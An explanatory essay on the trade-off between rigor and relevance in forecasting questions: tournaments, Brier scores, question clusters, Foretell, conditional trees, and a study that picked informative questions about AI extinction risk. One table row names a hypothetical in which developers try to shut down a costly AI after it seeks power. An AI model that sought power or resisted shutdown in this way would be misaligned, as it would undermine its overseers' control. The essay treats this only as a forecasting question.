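# The rigor-relevance trade-off in AI forecasting questions

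## Why precise questions often miss what policymakers ask

Writers of forecasting questions face a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question is rigorous if observable facts can settle it, so that someone can later score the forecasts. It is relevant to the extent that its answer bears on a decision someone has to make. A question narrow enough to settle without argument is often too narrow to help a minister or a general decide what to do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors named this the rigor-relevance trade-off in work on geopolitics. AI forecasters now face it too, when they want to know whether AI will become dangerous but can score only a question about a test result by a given date.

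### Forecasting tournaments and the Brier score

The problem became apparent in forecasting tournaments, contests in which people give probabilities for the same questions and organisers score their accuracy. The best known ran from 2011 to 2015, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university-based teams to find better ways to collect and combine forecasts. An example question in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* is whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions resolved within a year. Participants made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions over the four years, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*.

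The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. Each year it moved the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers into elite teams of "superforecasters". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts.

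IARPA ranked the teams by the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write it for a yes-or-no question as

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to an event that then happens scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. If the event does not happen, f is 0.3 and the score is 0.98. The rule rewards honesty. Someone who really believes 70 percent, and says so, can expect an average of 0.42; the same person claiming 90 percent to look decisive can expect 0.50, which is worse.

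None of this arithmetic works unless everyone agrees afterwards on whether the event happened.

### The clairvoyance test

Expert commentary seldom meets that condition. An economist who warns that a policy "might" cause a recession, all else equal, has said little that anyone can check. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 depending on context, and that all else is never equal. At a conference in June 2026, covered in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Tetlock gave "a distinct possibility" as another such phrase, with a range from 20 to 80 percent. A forecaster whose prediction fails can also claim that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Experts with a high reputation have good reason to like vague phrases, since a public number can lower their status and will rarely raise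 it.

The clairvoyance test screens out ambiguous questions. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), an essay in Foreign Affairs, contrasts "Will I fall in love?" with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" A clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as love, and by when, to answer the first question, but could answer the second with a yes or no. Tournament organisers aim for the same clarity with resolution criteria, written rules that state what counts as yes, by which date and according to which source.

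The imagined clairvoyant comes from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people choose under uncertainty by putting numbers on what they believe and what they want. Its practitioners had to get probabilities from experts, which they called probability encoding. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how a group at the Stanford Research Institute did this, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) explains the practice for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The question had to be clear because an expert who misunderstood which quantity the analyst meant would give a number for a different one, perhaps without anyone noticing.

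In decision analysis, probability encoding was only one step in studying a particular decision. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein discuss it together with sensitivity analysis, which identifies the uncertain quantities that would change the best choice if they came out differently. That second step made the questions relevant to the decision. Tournament organisers adopted the demand for clarity but had no single decision for their questions to inform.

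The test makes a question rigorous without making it relevant. Even the Jane Smith question doesn't fully capture whether someone will fall in love, because they might fall in love with somebody else or marry Jane Smith for her money.

Some forecasters, without noticing, answer the question they care about instead of the precise one they were asked. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls a question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong views instead answered whether Israel had killed him, and said no. By Tetlock's account, the investigators did find evidence of polonium, and the best superforecasters had kept in mind that it could have got there in several ways. The question was scorable, but its answer didn't settle what the people with strong views cared about, which was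 who, if anyone, had killed Arafat.

### The trade-off

In the same class, Tetlock spoke of "a tradeoff between rigor and relevance". Policymakers care about the stability of the Eurozone, Vladimir Putin's intentions and the robustness of the Chinese economy and political system, but nobody can enter those questions in a tournament as they stand. Two years later, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) wrote in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions."

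Karger and colleagues' 2022 report on existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, emphasizes the problem of time more than how specific a question has to be. Managing the trade-off is the first of ten challenges they list. They write that rigorous answers to the most policy-relevant questions "may take decades", and by then it may be too late to act. They do not expect to find a perfect question, so they call for a portfolio of questions with offsetting weaknesses. Some would have factual answers but uncertain relevance, while others would be clearly relevant but might never resolve cleanly. For the first kind they propose question clusters, which are sets of small questions that bear on a large one. For the second they propose reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts.

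A question can be both precise and important, so "trade-off" is a slightly misleading term. The claim is that policymakers' questions, as they word them, are rarely both, and that making them more precise usually sacrifices some of their importance. Tetlock describes the trade-off as a frontier that better question-writing could push outwards.

Abandoning precision doesn't solve the problem either. Scenario planners, who imagine several plausible futures without assigning them probabilities, can write about China's place in the world thirty years from now. But a set of scenarios that ranges from triumph to collapse gives an official little basis for a decision. Scoblic and Tetlock write that scenarios are often "too panoramic" to be useful, while a forecast gives "too narrow a glimpse".

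### Four causes of the gap

A scorable question can fail to be useful for several reasons, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

Some of the things policymakers worry about have no agreed measure. Good forecasters can estimate the chance that a skirmish with the Chinese navy in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by 31 December. But officials want to know, as Scoblic and Tetlock put it, how far China will threaten US interests over the coming years and decades, and nobody can define precisely what counts as an interest or a threat. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, call this gap between what people can measure and what they want to measure the problem of measurement. A longer definition does not close the gap. If a question writer declared China a threat once its navy passed a certain number of ships, the question would resolve, but analysts who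 agreed on the number of ships could still disagree about whether it was the right measure of the threat.

Other questions are clear enough but resolve too late. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With a rule for counting deaths, a clairvoyant could answer the question, but it won't resolve for a hundred years, so the forecasters will never see their scores. Tournament questions have had much shorter horizons. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment began a tournament in 2017 with deliberately longer ones, and its 240 questions still ran for an average of only 521 days, about four times as long as those of the Good Judgment Project, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*. Forecasts of distant events also deserve less trust. Scoblic and Tetlock write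 that on events three to five years out, even the best forecasters become harder and harder to tell from random guessing.

An event's probability also does not show what its consequences would be. "Will Vladimir Putin relinquish power within the next two years?" is a good tournament question, but a foreign ministry that learns the chance is, say, 15 percent still does not know how his departure would affect relations between Russia and the United States. An event with a 2 percent chance that would start a war may deserve more attention than one with a 60 percent chance that would reshuffle a cabinet. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore think it would be a mistake to base a decision on one specific forecast. Organisers could add questions about the months after Putin's exit, which would help somewhat, but "better relations" has no agreed measure either.

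The last obstacle is that policymakers need to know what a policy would change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters predicted how many people the disease would kill, but officials choosing among measures wanted to know how each would affect that number. Forecasters can be asked conditional questions, such as how many Americans will die if the government mandates masks and how many will die if it does not. Karger and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper against treating the difference between the two answers as the effect of the mandate, because masks may reduce deaths, but rising deaths may also lead the government to mandate masks.

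Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose that a severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely. The severe wave kills 500,000 people without a mandate and 450,000 with one; the mild wave kills 200,000 without and 180,000 with. The mandate saves lives in both. But suppose the government imposes it with 80 percent probability in a severe wave and only 20 percent in a mild one. News of a mandate is then a strong sign of a severe wave, and the honest forecasts are:

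- Expected deaths with a mandate: 0.8 × 450,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 396,000
- Expected deaths without a mandate: 0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 260,000

Anyone who subtracts one from the other will conclude that masks kill 136,000 people, although every forecaster involved believes that they save lives.

Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters to suppose that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else equal. This is much closer to what an official wants to know, but neither waiting nor better wording would let anyone settle the answer, because we can observe what happens with the policy or without it, but not both.

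### Are tournaments trivial pursuits?

Critics object that forecasting tournaments are "merely games of trivial pursuits", a phrase Karger and colleagues report in 2022. Tetlock admits that Spanish bond yields provide little information about whether the Eurozone will survive. He also reports that critics compare tournaments to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Researchers have studied accuracy because they have well-developed ways to measure it and much weaker ways to measure the quality of a question.

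Advocates of tournaments concede much of this. In a 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues even warned that tournaments could make policy debates worse by feeding them "misleading horse-race statistics" about whether amateurs are beating the experts. Academic indifference cannot fully explain the narrow questions, because people much closer to the decisions wrote them too. The intelligence community wrote IARPA's questions itself at first, and handed the job to political scientists at the Good Judgment Project only in the third year. At the 2026 conference, Karger advised starting with "questions that policymakers actually care about" and then asking how forecasting could help answer them.

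Karger and colleagues note that what makes a question good depends on its purpose, and one possible purpose is to tell better forecasters from worse ones. A question about Spanish bond yields may do that well even if the answer is useless to a minister. But the minister benefits only if skill on small questions carries over to large ones, and nobody can check this directly when the large question never resolves.

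Sometimes the answer to a narrow question is exactly what policymakers need. In the spring of 2011, the US government had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to Tetlock, several people put the chance at 90 or 95 percent, though the compound could have held a different terrorist or a paranoid businessman. The president had to decide whether to order a raid, and the probability bore directly on that choice. Forecasts of when a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive were similarly useful. In October 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock reported that forecasters gave a 68 percent chance that a vaccine would be widely available by the end of March 2021, and a school system or a treasury could use that number directly in its plans. In both cases the question was well defined, the answer would come soon, and the people deciding had a fair idea of what they would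 do with it.

Scoblic and Tetlock offer these as examples of short-term policy questions. They accept that forecasts are harder to connect to decisions that are difficult to reverse and play out over the long run. For those decisions, the criticism that precise questions are trivial still mostly holds.

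## Question clusters: many small questions about one large one

For decisions that play out over decades, Scoblic and Tetlock recommend question clusters: sets of short-run questions, each precise enough to score, that together bear on a large question nobody can score. Their example begins with four scenarios for China in 2050 from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation: "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding" China. For each scenario, analysts ask what they would expect to see in the next few years if history were heading that way. They then turn the answers into questions that pass the clairvoyance test. The cluster for "Triumphant China" might include:

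- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, on 31 December 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10 percent in 2023?
- When will the China Global Television Network have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America?

The questions cover military, economic and cultural power, so a single event is unlikely to decide all three. Officials can also use the forecasts before any question resolves. If good forecasters raise the chance that China will take the island from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy can act on that at once. The probability of the "Triumphant China" scenario should change much less. Suppose analysts would give it a 30 percent chance if China took the island and an 18 percent chance if it did not. The new forecast would then raise its probability only from 19.2 to 20.4 percent. Scoblic and Tetlock would want the whole cluster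 to move in one direction before the United States changed its strategy.

Intelligence agencies have long used lists of warning signs in a similar way. In the early 1960s, US analysts listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede an attack by the Sino-Soviet bloc. Scoblic and Tetlock think clusters improve on such lists because the questions leave no room to argue about what counts as a large manoeuvre, and because forecasts give warning before the event. They also cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events of their day would matter to history. They see this as a reason to spread the questions widely, but it is also a problem for clusters, because experts still have to pick the questions. Karger and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to ensure that people choose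 early warning signs well.

### The "fourth industrial revolution" cluster

One of Tetlock's clusters asks whether AI will drive a "fourth industrial revolution" that displaces large numbers of white-collar workers by 2040 or 2050. Experts nominated the indicators in 2015. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping* (Tetlock, 2016) lists five of them on a slide, and enough time has passed to check them.

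| Indicator | Date on the slide | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, against the champion Lee Sedol | 2016 | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Driverless Uber cars in Las Vegas | 2017 | Did not happen |
| IBM's Watson against the best medical diagnostician | 2017 | Watson won no such contest |
| Half of accounting jobs automated | 2020 | Did not happen; the United States alone still had more than a million accountants |
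| Robotics industry exceeds $155 billion | 2020 | Depends on whether the total includes drones, software and services |

Tetlock discussed the same cluster at an effective altruism conference in 2019. This time he gave 2018 as the date for the Uber and Watson items, which did not change the result for either. According to EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he thought AlphaGo's victory had raised the probability of the grand scenario "a little bit". From the whole set, he concluded that the future was coming "more slowly than some people might have thought in 2015."

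That was a fair reading of one clear success and several failures, but the items were weaker evidence than they looked. Three depended on particular companies. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, the same year its rival Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, so the Uber item failed even though the technology arrived. The accounting item would fail the clairvoyance test, because an accountant whose software does half the work still has a job. Tetlock also remarked that Congress has some control over the accounting outcome, presumably because Congress writes the tax code.

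The larger weakness is that none of the five items concerned language models, which have since done more than Go programs or robots to make AI capable of office work. The experts of 2015 could only suggest signs of progress for the approaches they had imagined, and slow progress on those approaches was poor evidence about others.

### Combining the answers

Tetlock's method, which he calls "Bayesian question clustering", relies on likelihood ratios. An indicator's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the large outcome will occur, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome will not occur. A ratio of 1 means that the indicator provides no information about the outcome.

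In the 2019 talk he showed a second cluster, on whether autonomous robotic warfare would be widespread by 2025. Experts gave a ratio of 2.5 to Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot finishing an Army land navigation course untethered by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned combat aircraft defeating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by the same year. In August 2020 an AI program beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Anyone who accepted the experts' ratio of 2.0 should then have doubled their odds of the scenario.

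An invented example shows how several answers combine. Say an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that AI will put millions of office workers out of work by 2040. Three indicators then resolve. A large bank halves its accounting staff (ratio 3), business spending on AI falls short of a threshold (0.5), and an AI system outperforms specialists at diagnosis (2). The analyst converts the probability to odds, multiplies by each ratio, and converts back:

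- Starting odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- New odds: 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.75
- New probability: 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43 percent

Now replace the diagnosis result with a report that the accountants' union has lost members at the same bank. Taken alone, this might also deserve a ratio of 2. But anyone who knows about the job cuts could have guessed it, so it adds nothing, and the correct calculation leaves it out:

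- New odds: 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375
- New probability: 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 27 percent

An analyst who counts the same news twice will believe 43 percent when the evidence supports only 27.

Karger and colleagues therefore want indicators that correlate highly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other. These aims conflict, because two indicators that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. The multiplication depends on a slightly different condition. Once someone knows whether the outcome will occur, neither indicator should give any further information about the other. Nobody can check this against data when the outcome is decades away, so experts have to judge it.

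The analyst also needs a second ratio for each indicator, for when the event doesn't happen. Suppose an event has a 40 percent chance if the scenario is coming and a 20 percent chance otherwise. If it happens, the ratio is 2; if it doesn't, the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. With chances of 4 and 2 percent, the ratio for a "yes" is still 2, but the ratio for a "no" is 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. The Chinese growth question has this defect because growth above 10 percent was improbable even for a China on its way to triumph, so the actual growth of about 5 percent in 2023 was little evidence against that scenario.

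Some critics doubt that answers to the small questions add up to an answer to the large one. The cluster on Chinese aggression that Tetlock presented in 2015 included interference with US naval forces, a clash with Japan over islands, fishing rights, a move against the Philippines at a disputed shoal, drone sales and defence spending. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that each event might be a brief response to a particular situation, and that several of them together would not necessarily show that China had become more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they did not "necessarily mean anything of the sort" and claimed only that they would tip a debate one way or the other. Even that depends on how much the questions overlap. Four of these six items concern confrontations at sea, and a single crisis could set off all four.

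### Foretell's five steps

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simpler version in 2020. It opened Foretell, a public forecasting site with about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students. Page and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Break a scenario for three to seven years ahead into predictors, the nearer trends that should lead to it.
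2. Find one or more metrics for each predictor.
3. Collect each metric's past values and ask the crowd to forecast the next ones.
4. Subtract the crowd's forecast from a statistical projection of the past values, or the reverse, to get the "trend departure".
5. Put the departures on a common scale and average them.

The scenarios come from *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020). In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions between the United States and China are high and the AI industry is in decline. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions are low and AI is booming. "Tense Economic-Security Balance" combines high tensions with a boom. The paper omits the fourth combination, low tensions and a declining AI industry, which CSET judged unlikely after consulting experts.

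Trade was one of four metrics for rising tensions. The crowd forecast $505 billion of US–China goods trade in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. To account for how erratic the metric had been, Foretell divided that gap by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval, $156 billion, and got a departure of 0.9. In 2019 trade was only $109 billion below its projection, but the interval was just $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. The 2019 fall widened the later interval, so a second shock of the same size produces a smaller departure.

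The other metrics for tension were visas for Chinese nationals with exceptional abilities (1.1), unfavourable American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The plain average of the four is 0.6. Page and colleagues note that an analyst who gave trade half the weight, airspace a tenth and the other two a fifth each would get 0.8, but they offer no rule for choosing between the two weightings.

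Trade in 2021 did not fall below the trend. Census figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December 2021* (2022) show exports to China of $151.1 billion and imports of $506.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2022) gives the total as $657.4 billion, about $10 billion above Foretell's projection. Replacing the trade forecast with the actual figure, while leaving the other three departures unchanged, lowers the plain average from 0.6 to 0.4 and the average that gives trade more weight from 0.8 to 0.3.

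The strong trade figure did not mean that relations had improved, either, because trade can grow while governments become more hostile. The Congressional Research Service judged that China's industrial and security policies appeared to have made commercial ties riskier, even as some American firms increased their exposure. Trade was therefore doubtful evidence about tension, whether it rose or fell.

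### Surprise and evidence

A departure from trend measures surprise. Whether it is evidence for a scenario depends on the likelihood ratio, which Foretell did not estimate. The table below shows the difference by taking the averaging one step further, from predictors to scenarios. A plus sign means that the crowd expected a predictor to move in the direction the scenario requires. The predictor values come from Page and colleagues, but they did not calculate the averages in the last row.

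| Predictor | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Pentagon AI investment | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Commercial AI investment | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Skilled migration | +0.3 | −0.3 | not used |
| Remote tech work | −5.2 | +5.2 | not used |
| Average | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

By this calculation, "Virtually Integrated", the only world with low tensions, comes out far ahead, entirely because of one metric, the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work. The pandemic was raising that share regardless of what happened between the US and China, so an enormous surprise gave little information about the scenarios. Conversely, if trade had been shrinking steadily for years, a further fall would not count as a departure from the trend, though it might still point to worsening relations.

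Page and colleagues avoided this result by not averaging across predictors, which they warned would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of metrics. They looked instead at which way each predictor pointed, and concluded that the two high-tension scenarios were close in likelihood.

Later events supported that judgment. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and the United States was restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, so "Tense Economic-Security Balance" comes closest of the three scenarios. Trade did eventually shrink. USAFacts' *What is the value of US trade* reports $332 billion in imports from China and $164 billion in exports in 2025. Those figures include services, so trade in goods alone, which Foretell counted, must have been below $496 billion. But the 2021 figure had pointed the other way, and an analyst who updated on it would have moved away from "Tense Economic-Security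 Balance."

Nobody can score the scenario as a whole. It includes conflicts in the South China Sea and a deeply partisan dispute over privacy, with no resolution criteria for either. Some of its eight predictors were also hard to measure. In June 2020, three of them, including public interest in automation, had no metric, only a note asking readers for suggestions.

### How accurate was the crowd?

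CSET later checked the first 16 metrics to resolve. The crowd's average error was 0.34 on the common scale, against 0.56 for the statistical projections. The crowd was closer on eight metrics and the projections on three, with five ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as eight to three would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time. The forecasters also knew about the pandemic, while the projections used only past data.

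CSET urged caution because the sample was small and some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. Some of the largest errors were on questions directly relevant to the scenarios. The crowd expected the Pentagon's AI contracts and grants to be well above trend, but they came in below it. Foretell had treated that expected rise as evidence for both high-tension scenarios.

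Even a perfect score on these metrics would show only that the crowd can forecast the metrics. Foretell's successors had little time to test the link between the metrics and larger outcomes. The site passed to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which has since closed the programme and left a read-only archive.

### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

Another CSET project, described in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), used a cluster to find out why experts disagreed. The large question was how relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would develop. According to CSET's summary, the researchers interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, then divided them into those who expected relations to improve over five years and those who did not. Both groups forecast the same metrics, as did nearly 400 Foretell users, who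 made more than 2,700 forecasts.

The groups differed significantly on three metrics. The optimists expected fewer Americans to have low confidence in the military, higher revenue for the big technology companies, and larger Pentagon contracts for them. CSET's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* reports a gap of half a billion dollars on the contracts for 2024. The crowd sided with the pessimists on all three metrics. The two groups had only 17 people between them, so inviting a few different people might have changed the pattern, but the exercise turned a general difference in outlook into specific claims that someone could check.

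Some of the metrics were only indirectly related to what they were meant to measure. To track distrust of the military, for instance, the researchers asked whether US forces would acknowledge, within a year, using an autonomous drone to identify and attack a human target. The experts' average forecast in CSET's *U.S. distrust of military/government* was 10 percent. A "yes" would matter to the large question only if it increased public distrust and that distrust made technology companies less willing to work with the Pentagon.

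The experts also disagreed about what one indicator meant. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger US technology sector would improve relations with the Pentagon, but none of the pessimists did. Even if forecasters correctly predict a rise in technology revenue, some optimists will count the rise as good news for the relationship and the pessimists will not.

In his 2015 class, Tetlock had suggested dealing with this by having commentators on opposite sides of a debate nominate the questions and state in advance how far each answer would change their minds. He expected famous pundits, with reputations to protect, to be hard to persuade.

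## Conditional trees: choosing questions by how much they would change a forecast

Conditional trees depend on the same kind of advance commitment. To build one, forecasters set out the nearer events that could lead to a final outcome, such as nuclear war, and estimate the outcome's probability on each branch. The questions in a tree are ordered, unlike those in a cluster, where an analyst has to judge how far they overlap. Forecasters estimate the probability of the second event twice, once supposing that the first has happened and once supposing that it has not, and continue in this way down to the final outcome. If the second event adds no information to the first, its branches end in the same probability, so the same evidence isn't counted twice. However, forecasters have to estimate many more probabilities.

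### A tree about AI catastrophe

Karger and colleagues drew an illustrative tree in their 2022 report. The first question is whether AI will score above 70 percent on APPS, a collection of programming problems, by 2030. The next is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in a year by 2045, and the ultimate question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| First answer | Chance of 15% growth | Catastrophe with that growth | Catastrophe without it |
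|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes 70% on APPS | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| AI does not | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Averaging over the growth branches gives the chance of catastrophe after each answer to the coding question:

- If AI passes: 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%
- If it does not: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%

The tree gives AI even odds of passing, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 7.4 percent. A second tree begins with whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series. The later numbers are the same on both sides, and the chance of catastrophe is 9.05 percent whether they win or lose. (No single forecaster could hold both trees, since they give different overall probabilities for the same catastrophe.)

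To grade the first question in a tree, Karger and colleagues ask a panel of superforecasters for forecasts on each branch and calculate an Evidence Ratio:

Evidence Ratio = |mean forecast after yes − mean forecast after no| / (ε + average standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much the forecasters disagree on a branch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The 2022 report gives no standard deviations for its example. If they were 8 percentage points after a pass and 2 after a failure, the average would be 5. Ignoring ε, the coding question would then score 12 / 5 = 2.4, and the Red Sox question would score zero.

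The formula has no term for how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise anyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its chance below one in 100,000, so asking about it in a tournament would almost certainly reveal nothing. A naval skirmish that kills a few people would change the estimate much less, but its chance might be 1 to 10 percent. Karger and colleagues advise teams to look for questions between these extremes, although the Tokyo question would score higher on the ratio alone. Opposite reactions can also cancel out. If half the panel thought a pass made catastrophe more likely and half thought it made it less likely, the two means could be equal even though everyone had learned something.

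*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode solved 9.66 percent of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, with five attempts at each. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that its Claude 3 Opus model scored 70.2 percent on APPS, just over the coding question's threshold and almost six years before the deadline. Anyone who had accepted the tree's numbers should then have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 7.4 to 13.4 percent. But the tree labels that branch "AI is strong at software engineering", and Claude 3 Opus could not do a software engineer's job, although it could write short programs. The update would also have been the same if AI had passed on the last day of 2029, though an early pass is better evidence of fast progress.

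### Grading forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can yet check the panel's forecasts for 2070, so Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast on every branch. The teams get their scores within days. If they cannot collude, each team's best strategy should be to work out the most defensible answer and expect the other to do the same. Karger and colleagues report that forecasters who predicted each other were often as accurate as those who predicted events directly, but this evidence comes from short-run questions. Two teams with the same misconception will also score well. And people can misjudge what others think. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants in an existential-risk tournament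 who were most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), used a measure that includes the event's probability. Value of information (VOI) is how far a forecaster can expect the answer to a nearer question, c, to move their belief about the ultimate question, U:

VOI = P(c) × D(yes) + (1 − P(c)) × D(no)

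Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. For a belief that moves from p to r, it is

D = r × log₂(r / p) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r) / (1 − p))

In the coding example, p is 7.4 percent and r is 13.4 percent after a pass or 1.4 percent after a failure:

- D(yes) = 0.0311 bits
- D(no) = 0.0557 bits
- VOI = 0.5 × 0.0311 + 0.5 × 0.0557 = 0.0434 bits

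News of a failure would have been more useful to the forecaster than news of a pass, because it would have left them almost sure that there would be no catastrophe.

Someone who starts out nearly certain has little left to learn, so FRI divides VOI by its maximum possible value for that person. For a starting belief of 7.4 percent, the maximum is 0.381 bits, and the coding question would remove 11.4 percent of the forecaster's uncertainty. FRI calculates this percentage for each person before averaging, so opposite reactions do not cancel out.

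### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

FRI's ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which it defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10 percent likely and would greatly change that person's estimate. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions.

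The interviews produced 75 questions, and FRI's staff wrote full resolution criteria for most of them. One expert feared that AI would leave "lots of people" locked out of control of their lives and that the response would be inadequate. The staff turned this fear into a question with five possible triggers, such as AI systems keeping at least 5 percent of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The final version dropped the condition that the response be inadequate, so the question could resolve yes even if a government fixed the problem.

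Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Learning the answer to the most informative question overall, about AI killing more than a million people, would remove an expected 6.34 percent of the uncertainty.

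Eleven experts also rated some of the questions. The table shows the average percentage of uncertainty that each group expected an answer to remove.

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or housing by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
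| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
| AI matches graduate students in a two-hour exam before 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

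FRI also built a tree from four of the superforecasters' top questions. Each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches, so seven superforecasters had to judge 16 combinations. They put the average risk of extinction at 0.94 percent. Their estimate rose to 10.7 times that if all four events happened and fell to about a third of it if none did.

The interviews also changed the mix of topics. Harms from AI made up 20 percent of the topic labels on interview questions and 7 percent on platform questions. Alignment, which concerns whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, made up 20 percent and 12 percent, respectively. Platform users wrote more about AI progress and investment.

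### How strong is the ninefold result?

One of the eight raters, a superforecaster, had a large effect on the averages. This rater gave the event in the lockout question only a 0.5 percent chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. Half of the rater's total extinction risk therefore came from cases where the event happens. The question scored 25 percent for this rater, compared with an average of about 0.5 percent for the other seven. Without that answer, the interview questions for 2030 would still lead by about six to one on the published averages.

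FRI also selected the two sets of questions unevenly. It chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity, but chose most of the interview questions after a quick round of ratings by the same superforecasters and by colleagues standing in for the experts. The ninefold gap therefore compares shortlisted interview questions with popular platform questions, and a typical interview question might score lower. Two questions that FRI picked at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings scored only 0.26 and 0.02 percent with the superforecasters.

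However, the quick round may have given the 2030 questions little advantage, because their quick and careful ratings had a correlation of only 0.03. Every rater gave the revenue question a quick score of zero, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the careful ratings. Ratings for later questions were much more stable between rounds.

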